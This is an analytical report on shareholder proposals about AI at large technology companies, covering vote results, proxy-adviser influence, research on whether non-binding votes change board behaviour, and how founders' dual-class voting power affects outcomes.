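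Average support for these proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026 at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which receive most of them, according to Glass Lewis. The table gives the main results from the latest meetings at those companies and Microsoft. The results come from Glass Lewis, Microsoft (2025) and Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*.

| Topic | Company and meeting | What shareholders requested | Votes in favour |
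|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records | 27.5% |
| Human rights | Microsoft, December 2025 | An assessment of how well it stops customers from using its technology to violate human rights | 26.3% |
| Climate | Amazon, 2026 | A report on how it will meet its climate targets despite AI's energy demand | 18.4% (20.1% in 2025) |
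| Climate | Alphabet, 2026 | The same | 7.4% |
| Climate | Meta, 2026 | The same | 6.9% |
| Training data | Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly in AI | 13.4% |
| Training data | Alphabet, 2026 | The same | 12.3% (12.4% in 2025) |
| Training data | Meta, 2026 | The same | 10.2% (9.9% in 2025) |
| False information | Alphabet, 2026 | An outside assessment of what more it could do to reduce false information | 9.3% |
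| Fossil fuels | Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| Surveillance | Alphabet, 2026 | A report on how weak control of user and customer data could assist surveillance and censorship | 6.0% |
| Board oversight | Alphabet, 2026 | Formal oversight of AI by the audit committee | 3.7% |
| Water | Alphabet, 2026 | A report on water use and AI | 1.5% |
| Censorship | Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on the risks of censorship in generative AI | 0.7% |
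| Workers | Amazon, 2026 | An AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% |

The climate proposal received a much higher share of the vote at Amazon than at Alphabet or Meta, and founders' votes account for most of the difference. Without the founders' votes, support would have been roughly 16% at Alphabet and 18% at Meta.

The two human rights proposals at Microsoft, both about how customers use its technology, received the most support. They followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit's access to some services after finding evidence to support a Guardian report that the unit was using them to watch Palestinian civilians. GeekWire reported that the proposal on misuse by customers had 58 co-filers and, unusually for a first attempt, the support of ISS, though Glass Lewis opposed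 it.

Microsoft's shareholders will vote on that proposal again on 8 December 2026. The filers now together hold more than $300 million of stock, up from $80 million a year earlier, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The other three shareholder proposals, listed in AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), concern climate disclosure, data operations in conflict regions and whether one person should be both chair and chief executive, and none is about the safety of AI models.

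The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, filed the training data proposals at Alphabet and Meta. The proposals asked each company for an annual report on the risks that improper use of data poses to its operations and finances, "and to public welfare". The report would also explain what the company does about those risks and how it measures success. A safety proposal could use the same template, replacing "external data" with "dangerous capabilities".

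As You Sow, Trillium and two religious investors filed the climate proposals. They asked each company to explain how it would meet its greenhouse gas commitments "given the massively growing energy demand" from AI and data centres, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. All three boards opposed the proposals.

Proposals elsewhere have done no better on average. At IBM, a request for a report on AI bias received 2.4% support in April 2026. At Shopify, 86% of the vote went against a proposal for a responsible AI policy, according to BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*. Universal Asset Owners lists Apple among the companies whose shareholders rejected AI proposals in 2025. The American Bazaar reported that Walmart's shareholders rejected one in 2026 on how AI affects its workforce. The best result outside the largest technology companies was at Digital Realty, a data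 centre operator, where support for a report on water risks rose from 10.4% in 2025 to 22.5% in 2026.

### The proposal on Alphabet's audit committee

The proposal closest to safety governance was about which of Alphabet's directors should oversee AI. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian nonprofit, filed it for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, a client it also represented at Shopify. The fund manager Parnassus Investments and the pension company PFA joined the filing, according to a SHARE press release (2026).

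The shareholders wanted Alphabet to amend its audit committee's charter, which sets out the committee's duties. The committee would formally oversee the responsible development and deployment of AI, and any AI risks that could affect the human rights of users and others. It would also review how Alphabet carried out its AI policies. Those policies presumably include Google DeepMind's safety framework, so the committee could have checked whether the company was following it.

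In a letter to other shareholders, SHARE (2026) made roughly this argument:

1. Alphabet is betting heavily on AI. Its capital spending rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025.
2. AI products have already led to expensive lawsuits. Google agreed to pay $68 million over claims that its voice assistant recorded private conversations, and it settled cases that accused Character.AI's chatbots of harming minors.
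3. No committee's charter mentions AI. In October 2025, Alphabet also deleted the audit committee's duty to oversee civil and human rights, which had been in its charter since 2020.
4. Shareholders therefore cannot tell whether directors check these risks systematically, or which directors would hear about a serious problem.
5. A written duty would solve this, and competitors such as Microsoft and Meta already have one.

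SHARE gave an example of why this might matter. In 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a commitment not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, and shareholders had no way of knowing whether the board was aware of the change.

Alphabet (2026) replied in its proxy statement that responsibility is already clear because the full board regularly discusses AI. A Risk and Compliance Committee, created in October 2025, handles legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including AI risks "as needed". The audit committee covers financial risks and infrastructure, and the compensation committee covers AI talent. The board said that broad charters let these committees be "nimble and flexible" as risks change. It also cited the directors' technical expertise and Alphabet's annual report on responsible AI.

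SHARE answered that Alphabet had explained this division of duties only because shareholders had filed a proposal. It also thought splitting the work among three committees, without writing AI into any of their charters, made it harder to hold anyone accountable. The annual report describes how the company manages AI but gives much less detail about what directors do.

SHARE was right that Alphabet's arrangements were vague, since "as needed" lets the committee decide whether to look at AI at all. But a shareholder could agree with that and still vote against having the audit committee oversee AI. That committee was an odd choice because Alphabet had just moved most non-financial risks from it to a new one, and the filers were asking Alphabet to move a large one back. Glass Lewis thinks some investors may also have worried that audit committees already have too much work.

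More importantly, the amendment would not have specified who could stop a dangerous release. A charter can require directors to review AI policies and still leave that unclear. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Google DeepMind had no clear decision-maker for stopping such a release.

The proposal received 3.7% of the vote, or about 8% excluding the founders' votes. This is surprisingly low, given that almost half of the American investors in a 2026 Glass Lewis survey wanted companies to write AI oversight into a committee charter or similar document. The same survey found that 63% of the hundred largest listed American companies had assigned AI to a particular committee, most often the audit or technology committee. Investors evidently like the arrangement in general, but few voted to impose it on a board that said it was already handling the matter.

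### Why support fell

Support for AI proposals that shareholders voted on in both 2025 and 2026 mostly did not fall, which suggests that investors have not lost interest in them. Support for the training data proposal hardly changed at Alphabet or Meta. The climate proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 10.5% in 2025 and 10.9% in 2026, according to Westcott, although support at Amazon fell slightly.

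The average seems to have fallen in 2026 largely because shareholders filed some very unpopular proposals. The table's ten results from that year at the three companies average 7.6%, the same as Glass Lewis' figure. Without the two least popular proposals, on Amazon's advisory council and Alphabet's water use, the average would be 9.3%. This is close to the 2025 average of 9.8%, although that may have included some very unpopular proposals too.

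The much larger fall from 2024 to 2025 is harder to explain, because Glass Lewis gives only an average for 2024. The mix of companies may have mattered. The same proposal can easily receive twice as much support at Amazon as at Alphabet, so a year with more Amazon proposals would have a higher average even if investors' opinions were the same.

Events may also have helped proponents in 2024. Arjuna Capital, an activist investor, led proposals on AI misinformation at Meta and Alphabet that spring. Fortune (2024) noted that the votes came just after Google's new AI search feature had produced advice to put glue on pizza, and during an election year when many people feared deepfakes. A similar proposal at Microsoft had received 21% in December 2023. Alphabet's 9.3% in 2026 was much lower, but it would have been about 20% without the founders' votes, so investors' concern about misinformation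 may not have fallen much.

#### Weaker proposals

Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the proponent has found a clear problem and a sensible solution. This fits most of the results. Microsoft's critics could point to misuse that the company itself had acted on, and the climate investors could cite targets the companies had set for themselves. Proponents of changes to how boards oversee AI had less evidence of this kind, and their proposals did badly even though governance proposals are usually the most popular kind. Governance proposals at technology companies averaged 37% support, compared with 13% for environmental and social ones, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026).

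Someone who wants a vote on AI safety should therefore base the proposal on a promise the company has already made. For example, a proposal asking Meta to report on whether it follows its own safety framework would be closer to the climate proposals than to SHARE's.

#### Different proponents

Conservative groups have become more prominent among proponents, and most of their proposals win little support. Cooley's review found that their proposals averaged 5% support across large and medium-sized American companies. Their social proposals at technology companies, which often concerned diversity, ideological discrimination, AI or data privacy, averaged 2%.

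This probably lowered the average for AI proposals in 2026, since a conservative investor filed the water proposal at Alphabet. But NLPC, which is also conservative, filed the AI proposal with the most support at both Alphabet and Meta, excluding founders' votes. At Alphabet, its proposal got more support than left-leaning investors' proposals on surveillance, misinformation and board oversight. Investors seem to care more about a proposal's content than about the politics of whoever filed it.

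#### Proxy advice

Westcott reports that ISS recommended voting for NLPC's training data proposals and against the three proposals from left-leaning investors at Alphabet. Across American companies in 2026, social proposals averaged 34% of the vote when ISS supported them and 10% when it opposed them. For conservative groups' proposals, the averages were 24% and 3%.

Cooley's lawyers warn that this is only a correlation. ISS may persuade investors, or ISS and investors may like the same proposals. At Alphabet, the misinformation proposal did not have ISS's support but still came within three percentage points of NLPC's proposal, so investors there were not just following ISS's advice.

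ISS's policies also do not explain the decline well. For 2026, ISS stopped generally supporting proposals on climate, human rights, diversity and political spending, and began judging them case by case. It supported four climate proposals that year, up from none in 2025, even though the new policy sounds less favourable to proponents. ISS gave different advice on different AI proposals at Alphabet, which suggests that it judges those individually too. Glass Lewis reports growing expectations that directors will oversee AI, but its analysis of the votes shows more sympathy for letting boards decide how.

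#### Political pressure and the general decline

Support for environmental and social proposals as a whole fell for four years before levelling off at 10% in 2026. The same decline probably affected AI proposals between 2024 and 2025, but it cannot explain why their support fell further in 2026, when support for the wider group was stable.

Political pressure on investors may have contributed to both trends. The SEC's warning to large investors came in February 2025, shortly before that spring's meetings, which fits the sharp fall in support for AI proposals. Since then, more than a dozen states have considered laws that would burden proxy advisers who disagree with a board, mostly by requiring a written financial analysis. As You Sow, which helped file the climate proposals, temporarily changed the voting service it offers investors to comply with a Texas law, so that the service always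 votes with management at Texas companies.

Officials increased the pressure before the 2026 meetings, but resubmitted AI proposals got about as much support as before. At Microsoft, a politically charged proposal about human rights also won more than a quarter of the votes. Pressure may have made some investors more cautious in 2025, but it doesn't seem to have made them abandon proposals they consider well founded.

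### What happened when SEC staff stopped reviewing exclusions

Zepralka and colleagues counted about 789 shareholder proposals submitted for the 2026 season, down from 951 the year before. Westcott counted fewer in both years, 714 and 898, but found a similar decline. A possible but unproven cause is the SEC staff's decision in November 2025 to stop reviewing exclusions, since proponents might not bother to write proposals that companies can simply leave out.

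That explanation does not fit the details very well. Environmental and social proposals fell by 32%, while governance proposals rose slightly, from 336 to 352. Fear of exclusion should have discouraged governance proposals too, since companies excluded a larger share of them. As You Sow instead blamed the SEC staff's February 2025 guidance and the growing political conflict over environmental and social issues. It said activists were moving from proposals to private talks with companies.

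Companies excluded 22% of proposals in 2026, compared with 24% in 2025. Some, including Goldman Sachs, printed proposals they believed they could have excluded. The number of AI proposals rose slightly while the total number of proposals fell.

Amazon was the exception. It kept seven of the 13 proposals that shareholders submitted off its 2026 ballot, including one on responsible AI. If it had excluded proposals at the previous year's rate, when SEC staff still checked its reasons for leaving them out, two or three of the seven would have gone to a vote. The responsible AI proposal might have had a better chance at Amazon than at Alphabet or Meta, because Amazon has no founder who can outvote everyone else.

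The SOC Investment Group responded by urging shareholders to vote against directors who had served on Amazon's nominating and governance committee. It objected that Amazon had excluded the proposals on responsible AI, immigration and union rights without properly talking to the people who filed them. The campaign failed. Westcott writes that votes "against" the directors ranged from 90% to 94%, but this must be a slip for votes in favour, because she presents the case as an example of how little investors objected. The six lawsuits over exclusions that season all involved other companies, and none was about AI.

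Shareholders may have to negotiate with companies to get their proposals on the ballot in 2027. Cooley's lawyers write that SEC staff have decided to stop responding to exclusion notices, which supports the National Law Review's account over A&O Shearman's. NLPC got Microsoft to promise to keep the existing filing thresholds for another year, whatever the SEC does, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). A small shareholder should therefore still be able to file a proposal on AI safety at Microsoft in 2027. NLPC has asked Procter & Gamble and Oracle for similar promises.

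## Whether non-binding votes change what boards do

No AI proposal won a majority between 2024 and 2026, and a board could lawfully have ignored one that did. Directors may still respond to a vote because they learn what shareholders think. A board that thought its shareholders were content might reconsider if 40% of them backed a request it had opposed.

Directors may also fear for their seats. Shareholders who can't order a board to publish a report can still vote against the directors who refused. This used to be a weak threat at many American companies, because an unopposed director needed only one vote to win under plurality voting. Under majority voting, a director needs more votes for than against. *Managerial Response to Shareholder Empowerment* (2024) examines laws that made it harder for boards to ignore shareholders' requests for majority voting. After the laws took effect, managers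 submitted 26.5% more of their own proposals to adopt majority voting.

Proxy advisers make the threat more serious by telling many investors at once which directors to oppose. By 2006, ISS was advising investors to withhold votes from an entire board that had failed to act on a proposal backed by a majority of the company's outstanding shares. But *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that lawsuits, regulators and political scrutiny are eroding proxy advisers' influence. Directors may therefore have less to fear now than in the years the best studies cover.

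### When votes fail to inform the board

Directors can learn from a vote only if shareholders vote for what they believe. In *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, Levit and Malenko (2010) used a mathematical model to study when a non-binding vote conveys shareholders' views to management. They concluded that it fails when shareholders most need it, which is when their interests are not closely aligned with management's.

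A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Five shareholders with equal stakes are voting on a proposal that has a 50% chance of being good for the company. Each investigates privately and reaches an opinion that is right 70% of the time. They want the company to adopt the proposal if it is more likely than not to be good. The managers dislike it and will adopt it only if they are at least 90% sure it is good.

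1. If all five vote for what they believe, three votes in favour imply a 70% chance that the proposal is good, and four imply a 93% chance. The managers will therefore adopt it only if it gets at least four votes.
2. A shareholder who thinks the proposal is bad knows that her vote matters only if exactly three of the other four vote in favour.
3. In that situation, three shareholders think it is good and two, including her, think it is bad. The chance that it is good is 70%, so she wants the company to adopt it despite her own opinion. She votes in favour.
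4. Every other shareholder who thinks the proposal is bad reasons the same way, so all five vote in favour regardless of what they believe.
5. The managers understand this, so they learn nothing from the unanimous vote. They still think the chance is 50%, and they reject the proposal.

If the managers had the same standard as the shareholders, three votes would be enough to persuade them. The doubtful shareholder's vote would then matter only if the other four were evenly split. The chance that the proposal was good would then be only 30%, so she would vote honestly, against it. A binding vote decided by simple majority would also let her vote honestly, because the managers could not require a fourth vote. Levit and Malenko found that binding votes always convey some information.

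An outside challenger can sometimes restore the value of a non-binding vote by threatening a proxy fight, a campaign to replace directors. Levit and Malenko found that this works only if the challenger's interests differ substantially from those of other shareholders.

The cost of a proxy fight may explain this. A challenger with the same goals as the other shareholders, but who had to pay for the fight, might not start one unless the proposal got four votes. Shareholders with doubts would then have the same reason to exaggerate their support. A challenger with an extra reason to like the proposal might fight after only three votes. Managers who expected this would adopt the proposal after three votes, and shareholders could vote honestly again.

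An investor who cares more about AI safety than other shareholders do could in principle be such a challenger. But no outsider can win a proxy fight against a founder who holds a majority of the votes, and a fight at Microsoft or Amazon would be extremely expensive. Few proxy fights anywhere reach a vote. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance counted only one by 1 June 2026 among companies worth at least $250 million. Challengers can also get what they want by threatening a fight and then settling.

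The model fits some kinds of AI proposal better than others. Shareholders have not seen most of a developer's test results, so managers can learn little from their votes about whether an AI system is dangerous, but more about how much risk shareholders are willing to accept.

Some investors may also vote for a proposal to protect their image. *Making sure your vote does not count* models large, diversified investors whose reputations suffer somewhat if they oppose an environmental proposal. If such an investor expects a proposal to fail, it can vote in favor to look responsible, with little risk that the proposal will pass. Managers who suspect this will discount the support a proposal receives, including votes from investors who want it to pass.

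### How often boards act on a majority

*Board of directors' responsiveness to shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) provides the best evidence on what boards do after losing a vote. It covers 620 non-binding proposals on corporate governance that won a majority at large American companies between 1997 and 2004. Boards had opposed almost all of these proposals up to the day of the vote, so acting on them meant changing their minds.

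Within a year, boards took a significant step towards carrying out 193 (31.1%) of the proposals that had won a majority. The rate averaged 22% until 2002, then rose to more than 40% after Enron and other accounting scandals made ignoring shareholders more embarrassing. Some boards acted only after a proposal had won several times. Counting each proposal once, however many times it won, boards eventually carried out about half. Other boards never acted. Bristol-Myers Squibb, for example, ignored majority votes for the same proposal six years in a row.

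Ertimur and colleagues also checked what happened to proposals that came fairly close to a majority. Of 301 such proposals, they chose 126 that asked for a simple change, such as removing a takeover defence, because they could easily tell whether the company had made it.

| Votes in favour | Proposals that boards carried out |
|---|---|
| 30–50% | 3.2% |
| 50–60% | 23.9% |
| 70–90% | More than 39% |

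The 3.2% represents just four proposals, and all four had received more than 40% of the vote.

Boards were also more likely to act if the proponent was a union or an institution, or owned more than 1% of the company. The share of independent directors made no clear difference. There was some evidence that boards followed competitors that had recently made a similar change. If AI developers behave the same way, it might help an investor to start with the company most likely to agree.

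Directors had a personal reason to respond. Outside directors whose board acted on a majority vote were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats over the following year, and about a third less likely if the proposal had received at least 70% support. They were also about a fifth less likely to lose seats at other companies. These are correlations, and directors who are good at keeping shareholders happy may keep their seats for other reasons.

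Directors who fear losing their seats may act on bad proposals as well as good ones. Gantchev and Giannetti found that proposals from the most active individual filers reduce a company's value if they pass. Shareholders occasionally support such proposals by mistake, and directors worried about their careers may then carry them out. An AI developer's directors could give in to a shareholder majority that wanted faster releases.

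### Narrow wins and narrow losses

*The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) estimates the effect of the vote itself by comparing proposals that barely passed with proposals that barely failed. A company where a proposal gets 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it gets 49.9%, so any difference in what happens next is probably due to the result. Comparing popular proposals with unpopular ones can't isolate that effect, because boards may favor popular ideas anyway.

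A study of 3,984 governance proposals from 1997 to 2007 found that, on the day of the vote, the share prices of companies where a proposal narrowly passed rose by 1.3% relative to those where one narrowly failed. After a week the difference was 2.4%. If investors had expected boards to ignore the results, prices should hardly have moved.

The price change on the day of the vote understates what investors thought the proposals were worth, because boards would carry out only some of those that passed. After adjusting for this and for the chance that one success would encourage more proposals, Cuñat and colleagues estimated that adopting a proposal raised a company's value by 2.8%.

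The method depends on neither side being able to control the result of a close vote. A board that sees it is about to lose may lobby the last few large investors, and boards with the best arguments or the most friends might then win more of the close votes. Cuñat and colleagues found no sign that companies where proposals narrowly passed differed in other ways from those where they narrowly failed, which is reassuring.

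Most of the effect came from proposals to remove takeover defences. Shareholders profit directly when a takeover becomes easier. They have less to gain from preventing harm to other people, so a narrow win for an AI safety proposal might not raise the share price.

Cuñat and colleagues found no significant price reaction when proposals passed or failed by a wide margin, presumably because investors had expected the result. A 10% vote for an AI proposal is also unlikely to surprise investors. If such a proposal alerts investors to a risk, as some of its supporters hope, it probably does so through the publicity before the vote.

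### Votes on pay and on social issues

Advisory votes on executive pay are a more encouraging precedent for proposals that fall short of a majority. Britain made these votes compulsory in 2002. *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (Ferri and Maber, 2013) found that companies responded to heavy opposition by removing terms that critics saw as rewards for failure, such as generous severance contracts, and by making chief executives' pay more sensitive to poor performance. British boards very rarely lost these votes, so most of those that made changes were responding to opposition from a minority.

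*Say Pays! Shareholder Voice and Firm Performance*, by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, examined close votes at US companies on shareholder proposals to introduce regular votes on executive pay. Adopting these votes raised a company's market value by about 5%. Shareholders seem to have valued the regular chance to object, even though the board could ignore them.

Advisory votes on executive pay have two advantages over most shareholder proposals on AI. They recur on a fixed schedule, so a board that ignores one knows it will face another. Directors can also respond to shareholders' objections by rewriting a contract, without changing the company's products. An annual advisory vote on whether a developer had followed its safety framework would also recur, but following the framework might mean delaying a model.

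Environmental and social proposals are closer in subject to AI proposals than the ones Ertimur and colleagues studied. They left these proposals out partly because the supporters may want something other than a higher share price. None had won a majority between 2002 and 2004 anyway.

By 2022 many more proposals were winning majorities. PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment, followed up 78 environmental, social and governance proposals that did so that year. Only half of the companies said they had carried out the proposal, at least in part, or were going to. For 20 proposals, PRI found no sign that the company had done or planned anything. The rate of one half is higher than the 31.1% for governance proposals, but it includes promises and relies on companies' own accounts.

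### Proposals withdrawn after a deal

Studies of votes leave out proposals that are withdrawn before the meeting because the company has made a concession. Suppose a pension fund files a proposal asking a developer to report on how its board oversees dangerous-capability tests, and the developer offers to publish two pages on the subject if the fund withdraws it. If the fund expects 10% of the vote, the two pages may well be a better outcome than holding the vote.

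Ertimur and colleagues give several reasons why a board might make such a deal. It may think the request is sensible, or have already decided to do what the proponent wants. It may want to stay on good terms with a large investor. Or it may want to avoid the publicity of a vote and expect the change to have little effect, perhaps because it can find ways to limit it. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a withdrawal reflects a real success or a concession with little effect, made so that a critic would go away.

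Companies and investors rarely publish their agreements, so there is little systematic evidence on how common each kind is. Researchers have mostly relied on the records of single investors, such as the Californian pension fund CalPERS. These investors are large and experienced, so their results probably overstate how well the method works.

If boards make deals with shareholders on the requests that are easy to meet, the requests that reach a vote will be the ones boards most want to refuse. Voting records would then make shareholder pressure look less effective than it is.

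Deals made after a proposal was filed can account for only a handful of successes on AI. About 90% of AI proposals since 2024 reached a vote, and companies excluded some of the roughly six that did not. Investors may have achieved more in private conversations that never led to a proposal, but those leave no public record.

### What a 10% vote can do

Boards carried out hardly any of the governance proposals that got 30–50% of the vote. AI proposals typically get about 10%, so boards are unlikely to act on many of them.

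However, a company can partly satisfy a request for a report more easily than a request to remove a takeover defence. It might add a paragraph on AI oversight to its next proxy statement without saying that a shareholder had asked for it. Ertimur and colleagues could not have detected partial responses to unsuccessful proposals, because they checked only for all-or-nothing changes. The proposal on Alphabet's audit committee may have had such an effect, since SHARE says it prompted the company to explain how its committees divide the work.

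The British pay votes suggest that a minority of shareholders can also influence a board by asking for something narrow that would be embarrassing to refuse. A proposal that Google DeepMind name the person who can stop a release would fit this approach better than one asking for responsible AI in general. It might still get only 10% of the vote, but the board could resolve the complaint by publishing one sentence.

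None of this evidence shows that a non-binding vote made a company hold back a profitable product. The governance changes in these studies mostly reduced managers' power or pay. Delaying a model could cost the shareholders themselves a lot of money, so an investor who asks for a delay should expect more resistance from the board and less support from other shareholders.

### Tesla's vote on investing in xAI

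In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on a shareholder proposal that the board authorise an investment in xAI. Elon Musk ran both companies. Glass Lewis's voting advice (2025) listed the board's recommendation as "undetermined". That is unusual, since Ertimur and colleagues found only two proposals in their sample that the board did not actively oppose. Glass Lewis recommended voting against the proposal because it thought shareholders shouldn't decide such a matter.

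According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn't Approve of Investment in Musk's xAI* (2025), the proposal on investing in xAI received 1.06 billion votes in favour and 916.3 million against. There were also more than 473 million abstentions, over twice as many as on any other proposal at the meeting. Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against.

| How to count | Support |
|---|---|
| Votes for, as a share of votes for and against | 54% |
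| Votes for, as a share of all votes including abstentions | 43% |

The proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI failed under Tesla's own rule. Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI anyway in January 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Tesla invests $2B in xAI despite shareholder vote rejection* (2026).

Most shareholders who voted for or against the investment wanted it, so the board was less defiant than it appears. Ertimur and colleagues would have counted the vote as a majority because they excluded abstentions. In their sample, 65 proposals won more votes for than against but fell short of the company's formal requirement. Boards carried out 21.5% of these, compared with 32.3% of the proposals that formally passed.

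The abstentions are hard to interpret. Some investors may have agreed with Glass Lewis that the decision belonged to the board, while others may have disliked the deal but not wanted to oppose Musk openly. The totals also don't separate Musk's own votes from everyone else's.

The vote did little to restrain the board, whether or not abstentions are counted. If the proposal had passed, the board could have cited it as shareholders' consent to a deal in which Musk had an interest on both sides. When it failed, the board could point to the abstentions or to the vote being only advisory. An investor who wants a safety vote to be harder to dismiss should check beforehand how the company counts abstentions and ask other supporters not to abstain.

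### Meta and child safety

Meta resisted shareholders' requests on child safety for years before it settled a lawsuit led by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey in August 2026. The states accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding what it knew about the risks. Meta denied this.

Reports differ on the maximum cost of Meta's settlement. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) gives $17 billion over ten years, and *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) gives $17.1 billion. Meta's own figure was about $18 billion, according to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026). Of this, $12.7 billion would go to the states, and the other $5.3 billion depended on TikTok and YouTube taking similar measures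 and making similar payments. The agreement still needed a judge's approval.

Meta also agreed to change its products. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent could lift. They would no longer see how many likes a post by a minor had received. An independent auditor would have broad access to information and the right to talk to the attorneys general.

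The votes achieved little of this directly. Meta settled in the second week of a federal trial, nearly three years after the states first sued, which suggests that the trial prompted the settlement. Meta's founder could also outvote all the other shareholders, so its directors had no reason to fear losing their seats over the issue. The studies of American boards give reason to expect much the same outcome.

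The votes may have helped in less visible ways. They make it harder for the directors to claim later that nobody had warned them of the risk. They may also have kept the subject in the news or encouraged officials to investigate. Showing that they did would require something like a board paper that discussed a vote, or a state's lawyer who used one as evidence. The shareholders asked first, but that alone is not enough to credit them with the settlement.

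The settlement could still help proponents at other companies. An investor in an AI developer could now tell fellow shareholders what ignoring a safety complaint cost Meta's shareholders.

Under the settlement, the default limit for minors would also fall from two hours to one if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreed to similar steps, according to NPR. Meta's chief legal officer said the framework's success depended on the other platforms following. Meta's shareholders could not have obtained this term by winning a vote, because even a binding vote would have applied only to Meta, while the states could pursue the other companies too.

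## Founders, partners and index funds that hold the votes

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, could outvote all other shareholders combined on child safety, so the reported results show little about what the others wanted. Independent support is a better guide, and it takes three numbers to calculate.

### Taking the founders out of the count

Suppose founders hold a share c of all the votes that exist, and shareholders cast a share T of them. The founders oppose a proposal, and it wins a share s of the votes cast. The votes in favour are s × T, and everyone except the founders casts T − c. Dividing the first by the second gives:

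independent support = s ÷ (1 − c/T)

Founders nearly always vote and many small shareholders don't, so a founder who holds half of all votes accounts for more than half of the votes cast.

At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, shareholders voted on a proposal that the company move to one vote per share within seven years. It received 31.1% of the vote. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 52.7% of all votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Applying the formula with the reported turnout of 91.3% gives independent support of about 74%.

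That turnout figure is too high for this purpose because it includes "broker non-votes", which are shares that a broker could vote only on the choice of auditor because the owner had sent no instructions. Shareholders cast only 87.2% of all votes on the proposal itself. With that figure, independent support is about 79%.

The same analysis puts support at 96% by removing all Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and assuming they all opposed the proposal. Class B has 58.9% of the votes, including 6.2% held by people other than the founders. Other directors and executives hold about a quarter of that 6.2%, and people who are neither hold the rest. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so outsiders don't know how these non-founder holders voted. If they all supported the proposal, so did a little under three-quarters of the ordinary one-vote shares. Under any of these assumptions,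 most outside shareholders wanted equal votes.

When outside support is close to 50%, the choice of whose votes to exclude can determine whether it is a majority. Alphabet reported 80.75% support for its executives' pay. Without any Class B shares, support would have been about 41%, and the analysis concluded that most outside voting power opposed the pay. But with only Page's and Brin's votes excluded, support would have been about 51%.

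The table applies both methods to the proposals on AI and related subjects.

| Proposal at Alphabet, 2026 | Reported support | Without Page and Brin | Without any Class B shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 79% | 96% |
| Training data | 12.2% | 31% | 38% |
| False information | 9.3% | 23% | 29% |
| Climate targets and AI's energy use | 7.3% | 19% | 23% |
| Control of user and customer data | 6.0% | 15% | 19% |
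| AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 9% | 12% |
| Water use and AI | 1.5% | 4% | 5% |

If we assumed that every shareholder voted, the middle column would have lower figures, such as 8% for the audit committee proposal and 20% for the proposal on false information.

The founders' votes defeated the proposal for equal votes at Alphabet, but the AI proposals would all have lost even without the founders' votes. Dual-class shares are therefore mostly not to blame for the failure of the AI proposals. Ending the dual-class structure would make the board more afraid of outside shareholders, but it wouldn't change those shareholders' views on AI.

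Founders' votes can also stop a proposal from coming back. A company can generally leave a proposal off the ballot when it is refiled soon afterwards if it got less than 5% of the vote in its first year. The founders' votes count towards the total, so at Alphabet a proposal they oppose needs about 13% of the other votes to reach 5%. The audit committee proposal got about 9% of the other votes, which would have been enough at a company without a controlling founder.

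### When index funds side with the board

Index funds can make a majority hard to reach even at a company with no special shares. Suppose they cast 25% of the votes at a company with no controlling founder, and all of them vote with the board against a proposal. To win more than 50% of all votes, the proposal needs more than two-thirds of the remaining 75%.

*The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies.

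A founder who can count on the support of index funds can win shareholder votes without holding a majority. If the founder casts 30% of the votes and index funds cast 25%, a proposal they both oppose cannot win more than 45%. The founder appears in the company's filings as a minority shareholder but will win every vote on which the funds agree with management.

Index funds' votes could also help a proposal pass. At Microsoft in December 2025, the proposal on data centres in countries with poor human rights records won 27.5% of the vote. If index funds cast 25% of the votes there and all opposed it, their support would have raised that to 52.5%. No other group of outside shareholders could give a safety proposal a majority in this way at Microsoft or Amazon.

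Founders and index funds should be treated differently when calculating support, though. A founder who votes against a proposal at his own company is defending his own decisions, while an index fund manager who votes against it may have considered the proposal and disliked it. Investors can exclude index funds to measure support among the remaining holders, but calling that figure independent support would be misleading.

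### How the developers differ

Founder control has become common among new technology companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This gives investors a financial reason to accept weak voting rights. Founder control may not have caused the higher returns, because founders with the most promising companies can demand the best terms.

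| Company | Who decides the result of a shareholder proposal | Who elects the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, with 52.7% | Page and Brin |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with roughly three-fifths | Zuckerberg |
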